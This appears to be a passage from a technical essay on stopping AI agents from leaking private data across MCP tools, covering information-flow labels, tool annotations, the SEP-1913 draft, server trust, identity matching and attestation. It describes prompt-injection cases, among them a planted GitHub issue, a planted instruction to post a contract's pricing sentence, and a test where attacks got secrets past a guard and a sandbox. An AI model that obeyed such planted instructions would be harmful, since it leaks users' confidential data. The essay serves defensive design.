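These labels would have prevented the leak that Invariant Labs demonstrated. After the agent reads the planted public issue and then a private repository, its context is both untrusted and private, and the policy then forbids public posts. The agent could still answer its user privately, and it could work on several private repositories at once, which Invariant Labs' limit of one repository per session would not allow. As Microsoft describes it, though, the policy applies only when the context is both untrusted and private.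 Private files alone leave the context trusted, so a user who asks for a public summary of recent private work might still publish a private detail by accident.

GitHub's server marks data "private" without listing who can read it, and the client requests that list from GitHub when the data is about to leave. An earlier version fetched the readers' names for every result. gokhanarkan (2026) calculated in *Add ifc label for search_issues tool* that a search with 30 matches in 30 private repositories would take 60 extra requests. Waiting takes fewer requests, and the list is current when the text goes out.

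Labels are easy to get wrong, as the same record of GitHub's code changes shows. In the first version of the search label, one public match made the whole result public, even if the other matches were private. A reviewer pointed out that a reader of the combined result must be allowed to read every private repository in it, and the developer reversed the rule before GitHub adopted the code. An early version for repository searches marked every result as public because the person searching could already see those repositories. That is enough for access control, but information-flow control requires checking whether everyone may read the result. GitHub corrected that label too. Specialists working on this exact problem made both mistakes, which would have let private text out under an official label.

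### What the prototype covered

GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, enforces the labels if the user turns on an experimental flag called `FIDES_IFC`. It keeps one label for the whole context. At publication, its built-in policies covered only some of the GitHub server's tools and no other MCP servers. Microsoft also added label checks to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, and developers can choose to hide untrusted text in variables.

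Microsoft released a gateway that adds labels for servers that send none. It supported selected tools in Microsoft's own workplace servers, such as those for mail and Teams. To add another server, somebody has to describe each tool's output, write a function that computes the labels for its results, and either write a policy for the tool or choose a built-in one. So in June 2026 nothing would have protected Dana's contract unless her company had done this work for both her file service and her chat service.

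Microsoft planned to work with the MCP community on a proposal for the protocol itself to support labels. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists everything new in the July revision, includes no such labels. The parts of the prototype did not yet share a single format either. GitHub's code from May puts its label under the name "ifc", while Microsoft's June example uses "com.github.ifc/labels" and can label parts of a message separately. A client written for one format would need changes to support the other.

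### Hints about tools

MCP has had a simpler way for servers to describe their tools since March 2025. A server can attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool, called tool annotations. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol list their defaults and the use a client might make of each:

| Hint | Meaning if true | Value if missing | What a client might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation |
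| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something | True | Warn the user first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside parties | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

A tool without hints therefore counts as risky in every respect the hints cover. However, many servers send no hints, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. In March 2026, according to the maintainers, no MCP client showed the hints in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by them. The closest widely used feature was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users had turned on.

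The hints describe a tool, not the data that passes through it. Dana's file tool has the same four values whether it returns the contract or the lunch menu. The boundary in `openWorldHint` is also vague. "Outside" may mean outside the company's network or outside the user's own machine, so the chat company could reasonably give its posting tool either value.

### The draft on trust and sensitivity

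A proposal known as SEP-1913 would attach hints to results as well (SEP stands for Specification Enhancement Proposal, MCP's process for changing the protocol). Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI wrote it after running into gaps in production. Morrow's summary, on the page for Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*, a related proposal, lists five fields. For Dana's contract, a file service might fill them in like this:

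| Field | Subject | Value for the contract |
|---|---|---|
| `sensitiveHint` | How sensitive the data is (low, medium or high) | High |
| `privateHint` | Whether the data is private | Yes |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether it involves outside parties | Yes, since the supplier wrote part of it |
| `maliciousActivityHint` | Whether it shows signs of an attack | No |
| `attribution` | Where it came from | The file service |

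A search result could carry separate hints for each item, and the client would attach hints to later calls. A Model Context Protocol blog post (2026) gives the rules for combining these hints. Sensitivity can rise within a session but never fall, a yes-or-no hint stays on once any source has set it, and the list of sources grows. These rules resemble FIDES's joins but use coarser labels.

A client could then refuse to send private data to any open-world tool. That would stop Dana's post if the chat company had marked its posting tool as open-world. It would also stop a summary meant for a channel with only Dana and Lee, because none of the five fields lists who may read the data.

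SEP-1913 was still a draft when the July revision came out. It would still have to be reviewed and accepted, and the Model Context Protocol then requires finished specification text, a reference implementation and a conformance test. An interest group with members from GitHub, OpenAI, Microsoft and Cloudflare is discussing it alongside five other proposals about annotations. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* limits the group to making recommendations and lists whether results should carry annotations at all as an open question. Most of SEP-1913 depends on results carrying them. Two of the group's members also helped build the GitHub labels in Microsoft's prototype, so the two efforts may well merge.

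kapil8811's *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK* is an experimental Python version of SEP-1913. It includes a policy engine, a mock clinic with eight annotated tools, and a demonstration that blocks a leak between agents. The contribution was still waiting for approval in April 2026. The current version of MCP, revised in July, contains nothing from SEP-1913, so it gives services no standard way to mark a document as confidential.

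### Servers that lie

Justin Spahr-Summers, who helped create MCP, asked during the review of the original hints how a client could use them if it can't trust them. For example, a server can mark a tool as read-only even though the tool deletes files. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore all hints from untrusted servers. SEP-1913 doesn't solve this problem, and gyorgy writes in *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer* that its new fields let honest servers express more but do nothing to expose dishonest ones. Hints also enforce nothing on their own, since a client may read "private" and send the data anyway.

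MCP's maintainers accept both points but reply that hints are still useful as long as nobody treats them as guarantees. A company that runs its own servers can base policy on their hints, while hints from a server found on the internet are for information only. A policy engine can weigh a hint against other evidence, and a client can tighten its approvals after running a tool that returns untrusted content. To guarantee that a tool can't send data out, the maintainers point to network controls and sandboxing (running the tool in a confined environment). In their view, any proposal that works only if the annotation is true belongs in the authorization layer, the transport or the software that runs the agent.

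That division is sensible, but it doesn't quite fit Dana's case, because the check depends on a true list of readers, which only the file company has. It helps to ask what a server's operator would gain from each kind of lie.

If the file company marked the contract as public, it would expose its own customers' documents, so a client can reasonably accept a service's restrictions on the data it holds. An attacker who runs a server has more to gain from a false integrity label, because marking planted instructions as trusted would defeat any policy that relies on that label. A client should therefore treat text from an unfamiliar server as untrusted, whatever its label.

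A destination's operator has the strongest motive to misstate its policy. If a client used the destination's own policy, a server like Croce and South's weather service could supply one that allows every call, or return a member list with only the user on it. The client would then send it the bank's data even if the bank had labeled that data correctly. So the client, or whoever administers it, has to choose the policy for any destination it hasn't vetted, and the safe choice is to treat that destination as public.

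A server can also cause trouble by labeling its data too restrictively. For example, a hostile weather service could label its forecast as readable by nobody. In a client with a single context label, the intersection of readers would then be empty, and the agent couldn't send anything to anyone for the rest of the session. No data would leak, but the user may turn the checks off in response.

Before a client relies on a server's labels, it needs to be sure which server it is dealing with. MCP's July revision has servers add their name to each result, but the documentation for MCP's *mcp types* describes this name as unverified and unfit for security decisions. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, objects more broadly that MCP standardises messages but not trust, since a host accepts a server's list of tools without verifying it. His proposed extension adds an admission step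 that determines which servers an agent may use and at what level of sensitivity. A company could also use this step to decide which servers' labels to accept.

### Whether one company's labels mean anything at another

Two honest companies may still mean different things by the same label, especially a word like "confidential". One may use it for anything its staff shouldn't publish, and another for files that only named people can open. Suppose the file service rates the contract "high" and the chat service rates the project channel "high" because outsiders can't join. A client that compares levels would allow the post, and Sam would read the sentence.

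Lists of people avoid this problem, but only if both companies identify people in the same way. Microsoft's example compares user IDs on the label with user IDs from Teams, which works because the two use the same kind of ID, presumably from one company directory. GitHub identifies collaborators by their GitHub usernames. Dana's two companies would probably each have their own account numbers:

| Person | File service | Chat service |
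|---|---|---|
| Dana | f-17 | c-204 |
| Lee | f-22 | c-311 |
| Sam | None | c-350 |

The contract's readers are {f-17, f-22}. If the client removes these IDs from the members of a channel that holds only Dana and Lee, {c-204, c-311}, both members remain and the client blocks a post that the policy allows. Mismatched IDs like these are safe but make the labels useless. Usernames are riskier, because if the file service's "lee" and the chat service's "lee" are different people, the client may allow a post to a stranger.

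Something has to translate between the services' reader lists. Email addresses are the easiest way to match people, though a person may use different addresses at different services, and a company may reassign a former employee's address. An identity provider that signs Dana's colleagues in to both services can match them more reliably, because it has a record of which accounts belong to whom. It can't match a supplier's employee who has a guest account in the channel but no account with the company. Groups also need translating, because a reader list may contain "Finance" instead of names, and the chat company can't tell who is in that group.

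Translation also conflicts with privacy. Bertocci advises giving a person different identifiers at different services to stop the services from matching their records, but a shared identifier on every label would let them do it. The client could match the identifiers itself and send the chat company no reader list, but then the chat company couldn't run the check itself.

### When a service sends no labels

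Most services currently send no labels, so a client's defaults will matter more than its policies for some time. Microsoft suggests that clients derive cautious labels from what they already know. A client would assume that everything in a call's arguments may appear in the result, mark results from open-world tools as untrusted, and mark results from tools that require a login as private. Clients can also use MCP's hints to set equally cautious policies. For example, a client can freely call read-only tools that don't interact with external entities, call other read-only tools only if all the arguments are public, and ask the user before doing anything destructive.

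How a client treats unlabelled data matters even when the service sends labels. If GitHub's server can't look up whether a repository is private, it returns the data without a label. *Add ifc label for get_file_contents tool* (gokhanarkan, 2026) describes the label as "best-effort metadata, not security gating yet". A client that treats unlabelled data as public could leak private data whenever that lookup fails.

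The cautious default for Dana's contract is "private". Without a reader list, a client can confirm only that Dana may read the contract, because the agent opened the file with her token. The client therefore has to ask about every post based on the contract, even in a channel for Dana and Lee. It has to treat the lunch menu the same way, since the file service requires a login for that too. The supplier's press release also becomes private if Dana's agent reads the copy in her files instead of the one on the supplier's website.

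In the earlier example of 1,000 posts a day with 20 leaks, marking the sessions that had read a restricted file blocked four harmless posts for every leak. Suppose 600 of the posts come from sessions that have read some file, restricted or not. Without labels from the file service, a client that marks whole sessions would block all 600, which is 29 harmless posts for every leak. A client that tracks individual values would block fewer, but it would still block every post that quotes a harmless file. The file company could prevent most of these unnecessary blocks by sending the reader list it already has.

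## Which failures each layer stops

Dana's file and chat companies check the calls that reach them, and her client can track labels between those calls. Two checks are duplicates if they fail in the same cases and complements if they fail in different ones. Suppose the file service and the client both stop the agent from deleting files but allow an edit that empties one. Removing either check would then lose nothing. If only one of them allows that edit, the other still blocks it, so both are worth keeping.

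In the table, "client tracking" means a client like FIDES or CaMeL that applies the readers policy to every post.

| Failure | Provider's own checks | Client tracking | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planted instruction makes the agent post the pricing sentence | Accept a valid call | Refuses, because Sam may not read the text | Client |
| A thief uses Dana's file token on another machine | Can refuse an expired, cancelled or key-bound token | Never runs | Provider |
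| Dana's client doesn't track flows, or she has turned tracking off | Accept a valid call | Absent | Neither |
| The file service labels the contract as public | Accept a valid call | Allows the post | Neither |
| The file service sends no label | Accept a valid call | Refuses or asks, if it treats unlabelled text as private | Client, with needless prompts |
| The agent requests a file outside its token's scope | Refuse | Can refuse earlier, if it has the same rule | Both |
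| The agent posts in a channel closed to all agents | Refuse | Can refuse earlier, if it has the same rule | Both |
| The agent posts restricted text in a channel it may normally use | Accept a valid call | Refuses | Client |
| The agent's choice of calls reveals a secret | Can limit what its own responses reveal | Misses most cases unless it restricts the whole session | Often neither |

Client tracking stops the planted instruction, however persuasive, but only because the resulting post breaks the readers policy. An attacker could instead have the agent post the lunch menu a hundred times in an hour. The readers policy allows every copy because everyone in the channel may read the menu, but a chat service that caps agents at 50 messages an hour would stop half of them.

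Token theft is the reverse case. The client can make theft less likely, but once a thief has the token, only the services can act. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) requires that the language model never have access to the agent's credentials, so that a prompt injection can't make the model reveal them. The IETF draft *OAuth 2.0 Attestation-Based Client Authentication* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) ties the refresh token, which a client uses to get new access tokens, to a private key held by one copy of the program, so a thief who copied only the refresh token couldn't use it. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) warns that malware which also extracts the key and the agent's current evidence of identity can act as the agent until they expire.

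A wrong label can defeat both layers because both rely on the file company's records. If an administrator accidentally gives the whole company access to the contract, the client will allow the post and the file service will let Sam open the contract.

Some secrets leak through the agent's choice of calls. The thumbs-up that depends on a penalty clause gets past FIDES unless the client applies its policy to reactions, and the chat service receives an ordinary reaction. A provider can help when the leak comes through its own responses, such as when an agent learns something from the number of matches in a search on a hidden field. Millstone and colleagues note that error messages, ranking and timing can carry information too. They require whoever connects a service to their proxy to make those responses safe, refuse the call or document the remaining leak. Removing the information before it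 reaches the agent is up to the service or a proxy in front of it, because a client can only label what has already arrived.

### A leak has to pass both layers

Let c be the chance that the client lets a leaking post out, and p the chance that the chat service then accepts it. The leak succeeds with probability

c × p.

The chat service receives the same call in a leak as when Dana dictates the pricing sentence, so p is also the share of those dictated posts that it accepts. If c were 5% and p were 10%, only one leak in 200 would succeed, but the service would also reject 90% of the dictated posts. If it accepts them all, p is 1 and the leak succeeds with probability c, just as it would if the chat service checked nothing. Text that is recognisably secret, such as an API key, is an exception.

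The file service can still reduce what there is to lose. Suppose agents would make n leaking posts if they could open every restricted file, spread evenly over those files, and the file service lets agents open only a share r of them. The expected number of successful leaks is

n × r × c × p.

In an invented example, a company's agents make 10,000 posts in two weeks, and 200 of them would quote a restricted file to someone who isn't allowed to read it. Clients with tracking miss 5% of leaks and, for simplicity, never block a harmless post.

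| Arrangement | Successful leaks | Harmless posts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No client tracks flows | 200 | 0 |
| Every client tracks flows | 10 | 0 |
| Clients without tracking make a tenth of the posts | 29 | 0 |
| Clients without tracking make a tenth of the posts, and the chat service refuses a random tenth of all posts | 26 | 980 |
| Clients without tracking make a tenth of the posts, and the file service withholds 60% of restricted files from agents | 12 | 0 |

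When a tenth of the posts come from clients without tracking, those clients cause 20 of the 29 leaks. The company would gain more by moving everyone to a tracking client than by improving the tracker. Random refusals at the chat service stop three leaks but also block 980 harmless posts. Withholding files stops 17 leaks without blocking any posts, but agents can no longer answer private questions about those files.

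The relevant p is the service's acceptance rate for leaks the client has already missed, which may be higher than its rate for leaks in general. If two checks each miss 5% of leaks for unrelated reasons, one leak in 400 gets past both. If they miss the same leaks because they use the same outdated list of readers, one in 20 gets past both.

The formula also assumes that every call has to pass both checks. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) tested a setup where this wasn't true. A coding agent had to upload a status report to an approved service from inside a sandbox with no network access. When a guard approved an upload, a program outside the sandbox sent it. The attacker planted an instruction to send a secret to the same service.

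The sandbox alone prevented all observed harm, but it also blocked honest uploads, so the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in a pilot and 12 of 24 in a larger set. With the outside program, both the honest uploads and the secrets got through, because the guard checked the address but not the contents, and its approval in effect overrode the sandbox's refusal. Singh and Srinivasa conclude that "destination authorization is not payload authorization", which also applies to a chat service that has approved Dana's channel.

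They then refused any upload that contained a complete line from a secret file. This let all the harmless work through, but two attacks got past it by sending the secret's value without the rest of its line. The tests were small and used one model, so they show that such a combination can fail but don't establish how often it does.

### Where the layers overlap

Lists of permitted tools, read-only modes and limits on recipients often do the same job whichever layer enforces them. If Dana's company wants her agent to read files but never change them, it can remove the editing tools from her client or give the agent a token with only the "read files" scope. Either one ordinarily stops an edit. If the company wants only one, the token is usually the better choice. Millstone and colleagues note that hiding a tool from an agent is not enough if the tool still works when called. An agent with a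 command line might call it directly, and so could a thief with Dana's token.

The client's copy can still keep the agent from planning to use a tool that will fail, and it can be narrower than any scope the provider offers. If the chat service's only posting scope covers every channel, the client may be the only place to limit the agent to one.

Repeating the client's check at the provider is most useful when the provider has newer information. Suppose the client fetches a channel's member list and finds only Dana and Lee, but Sam joins a second before the post arrives. If the client sends the list of permitted readers with the post, the chat service can compare that list with the channel's members when it publishes.

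Prompting the same person twice usually adds little protection. If the client asks Dana to approve a post and the chat service asks again, she will probably approve the second request without reading it. Kasselman and colleagues don't accept a click in the agent's own window as authorization, so they want the client to turn it into a request to the authorization server, which can ask Dana through an app on her phone. This stops a faulty client from inventing her consent. A single prompt, sent through the authorization server with the client's record of where the text came from, would probably work best.

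### Proof that a client tracks flows

The file company could let only clients that track information flows open the contract, so Dana would keep her private answers. But a client can falsely claim to track flows, so the company needs proof.

OAuth's nearest mechanism is client attestation, in which a trusted party vouches for a particular copy of a program. In the draft by Looker and colleagues, it works like this:

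1. The copy on Dana's machine creates a private key and gathers any evidence about itself, such as statements about its software or operating system.
2. It sends the evidence to an attester, typically a server that belongs to the program's maker.
3. The attester checks the evidence and signs a statement that links the program to the key.
4. The program presents the statement to an authorization server or an API, along with a freshly signed message that proves it holds the key.

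An API can signal that it requires this. The draft also protects Dana's privacy, because the attester doesn't learn which services she uses. By October 2026 the OAuth working group had reached consensus on the draft, but the IETF had not yet published it as a standard.

The signed statement generally means that the attester has verified that the program is genuine and unmodified. It may also describe the policy the attester applied. Looker and colleagues don't specify what evidence the program must supply, and they warn that every claim is only the attester's assertion. An attester could add a claim such as "tracks information flows", but servers must ignore claims they don't understand, so it would have no effect until the provider and the attester had agreed on what it meant.

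McGuinness proposes claims specifically for agents that identify the individual session and, optionally, the agent's platform, model and runtime environment. The session identifier would let the chat company distinguish Dana's contracts agent from her travel agent, even if both are copies of the same program. None of these claims covers what the agent may do with data. The evidence for them varies in strength and may come from the agent's own platform, an independent party or protected hardware. For an agent on Dana's laptop, a platform normally vouches only that it issued the session to her account, not that the laptop is free from tampering. McGuinness notes that identifying an agent doesn't limit what it does within its permissions after a prompt injection.

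A trusted execution environment can provide stronger proof. It is an isolated area of a computer whose hardware can sign a description of the code running there. Jin, Duan and colleagues used one to prove that a specific safety check ran before an agent replied (*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, 2026). The check and a wrapper around the agent run inside the isolated area. For each reply, the hardware signs a fingerprint of that code together with a fingerprint of the user's message and the reply. Anyone with the public source code can verify the proof.

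Jin and colleagues altered the check's code, the signed document and the reply in 210 trials, and verification caught every change. Running the agent this way added 34% to response times on average, and the machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small ordinary server. They stress that verification is not a proof of safety. One of the checks they used, a model that classifies harmful content, found only 54% of unsafe cases. The agent's developer might also find inputs that fool the check, or exploit a flaw in the wrapper to bypass it.

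A label tracker suits this kind of proof better than a classifier, because its rules are ordinary code and a cleverly worded message can't talk it into a different answer. The chat company could demand that each post arrive with proof that a known tracker had approved it. The leak and the dictated post would then no longer look alike, because only the dictated post could arrive with a valid proof. Here is what the company would need to establish:

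| Question | What could answer it |
|---|---|
| Is this a genuine copy of the program? | Client attestation, if the company trusts the attester |
| Does the program contain a tracker? | A signed fingerprint of its code |
| Is tracking on, with a readers policy? | A signed fingerprint that also covers the settings |
| Did this particular post pass the check? | A separate proof for each post |
| Did the contract arrive with the right label? | Nothing in the client's attestation, since the file service supplies the label |
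| Did Dana paste the sentence in from elsewhere? | Nothing in the client's attestation |

Omega, a platform for running agents in the cloud, comes closest to covering the first four rows. According to *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), its proof covers the software that supervises the agent, the agent's code, the language models, the user's input, the user's policy and the result. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of such systems, reports that Omega evaluates its policy inside the protected hardware before each tool call. However, Omega returns its proof to the user, and Dana's chat company would need a proof that reached the tool provider and named a flow policy the provider recognised.

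Proof about the agent's code alone would not be enough. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email skill, a packaged ability with written instructions for the model. Two versions of the skill have identical code, which always sends whatever text the model supplies. One version's instructions tell the model to use a fixed template, and the other's tell it to include a password. A reviewer who examines only the code can't distinguish them. The provider needs to verify the check that runs on each call. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) takes another approach for agents on supercomputers, certifying that an agent's observed actions fit the job it has permission to do. Dana's leak might well pass that test, since her job for the agent was to post an update.

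Other work has the server prove something to the client, rather than the reverse. Metere's extension has the agent's software check a server's signed clearance before using it. *ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) requires a remote server to show that it is running the expected software before it may carry out a risky call. This protects Dana from a swapped or outdated chat server, but it gives the chat company no evidence of how her client handles data. The paper also excludes prompt injection from its scope.

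Providers that demanded proof would also have to decide which attesters and trackers to accept, which would favour large software makers over people who build their own clients. Attestation seems most worthwhile for a small set of sensitive files that the provider would otherwise block agents from accessing.

### Who argues for which division of work

Disagreements about where to put the main check come largely from disagreements about whom to distrust.

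In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) of Red Hat argue that the whole agent loop should run on the server when several customers or departments share one document store. A faulty or compromised client can skip a filter or call a forbidden tool, and a server cannot enforce rules in software it doesn't control. In their tests, searches without access checks returned another customer's documents in 98% to 100% of attempts. They accept that a server-run loop is less flexible and slower for local tools, and they expect systems to combine the two approaches, with the server enforcing the security rules and the client deciding how to assemble the agent.

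Tracking data across tools works well when one organisation runs everything. If the file company ran Dana's agent, it could track the contract's text into the chat call. But it would then be the client, with her chat token and a copy of everything her agent read, and it still couldn't control her agents at other companies.

Millstone and colleagues distrust the agent and whoever configures it, so their proxy lets the data's owner make the final decision on access. They keep the check outside the model because a prompt would rely on the same fallible system to interpret a task and police itself. Kasselman and colleagues, who include people from AWS, OpenAI and Okta, similarly leave the final decision on access to the authorization server. Both arguments are strong for access rules, but neither approach shows where the sentence that Dana's agent is about to post came from.

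The argument for enforcing the rules in the client depends on its record of where data came from. Li, Wang and colleagues want to decide whether to allow a call immediately before the tool runs, because only then are the call's arguments, the user's request and that record all available while the call can still be stopped. The record is hard to keep, however, and their system's search for copied secrets misses paraphrases, translations and text split into fragments. Costa and colleagues avoid this weakness by labelling everything the model writes according to what it has read, but their method blocks more harmless calls.

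The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol allow several arrangements, partly because their users want different things. They report that developers of autonomous agents find confirmations a nuisance and rely on sandboxes, while large companies want servers to describe their tools in more detail. A sandbox can limit which services an agent reaches, but Dana's agent needs to reach both of her services.

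Some designs divide enforcement between the client and the tool provider. In *Agentic AI Defense* (2026), the server signs each result with its origin, and code in the client checks that record before any call with serious consequences, such as a payment or an outgoing email. A person or policy can mark a particular value as trusted, and the system logs the decision. Ding and colleagues combine policies from both sides. The client's policy limits what a call may do, the provider's policy decides which server software is acceptable, and a risky call goes ahead only if it satisfies both. If the two policies conflict, the call fails.

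Labels from the file company would stop the leak of Dana's contract without attestation, because the leak involves no dishonest party. A file company worried about careless or dishonest clients would have to require attestation or keep the contract away from agents.
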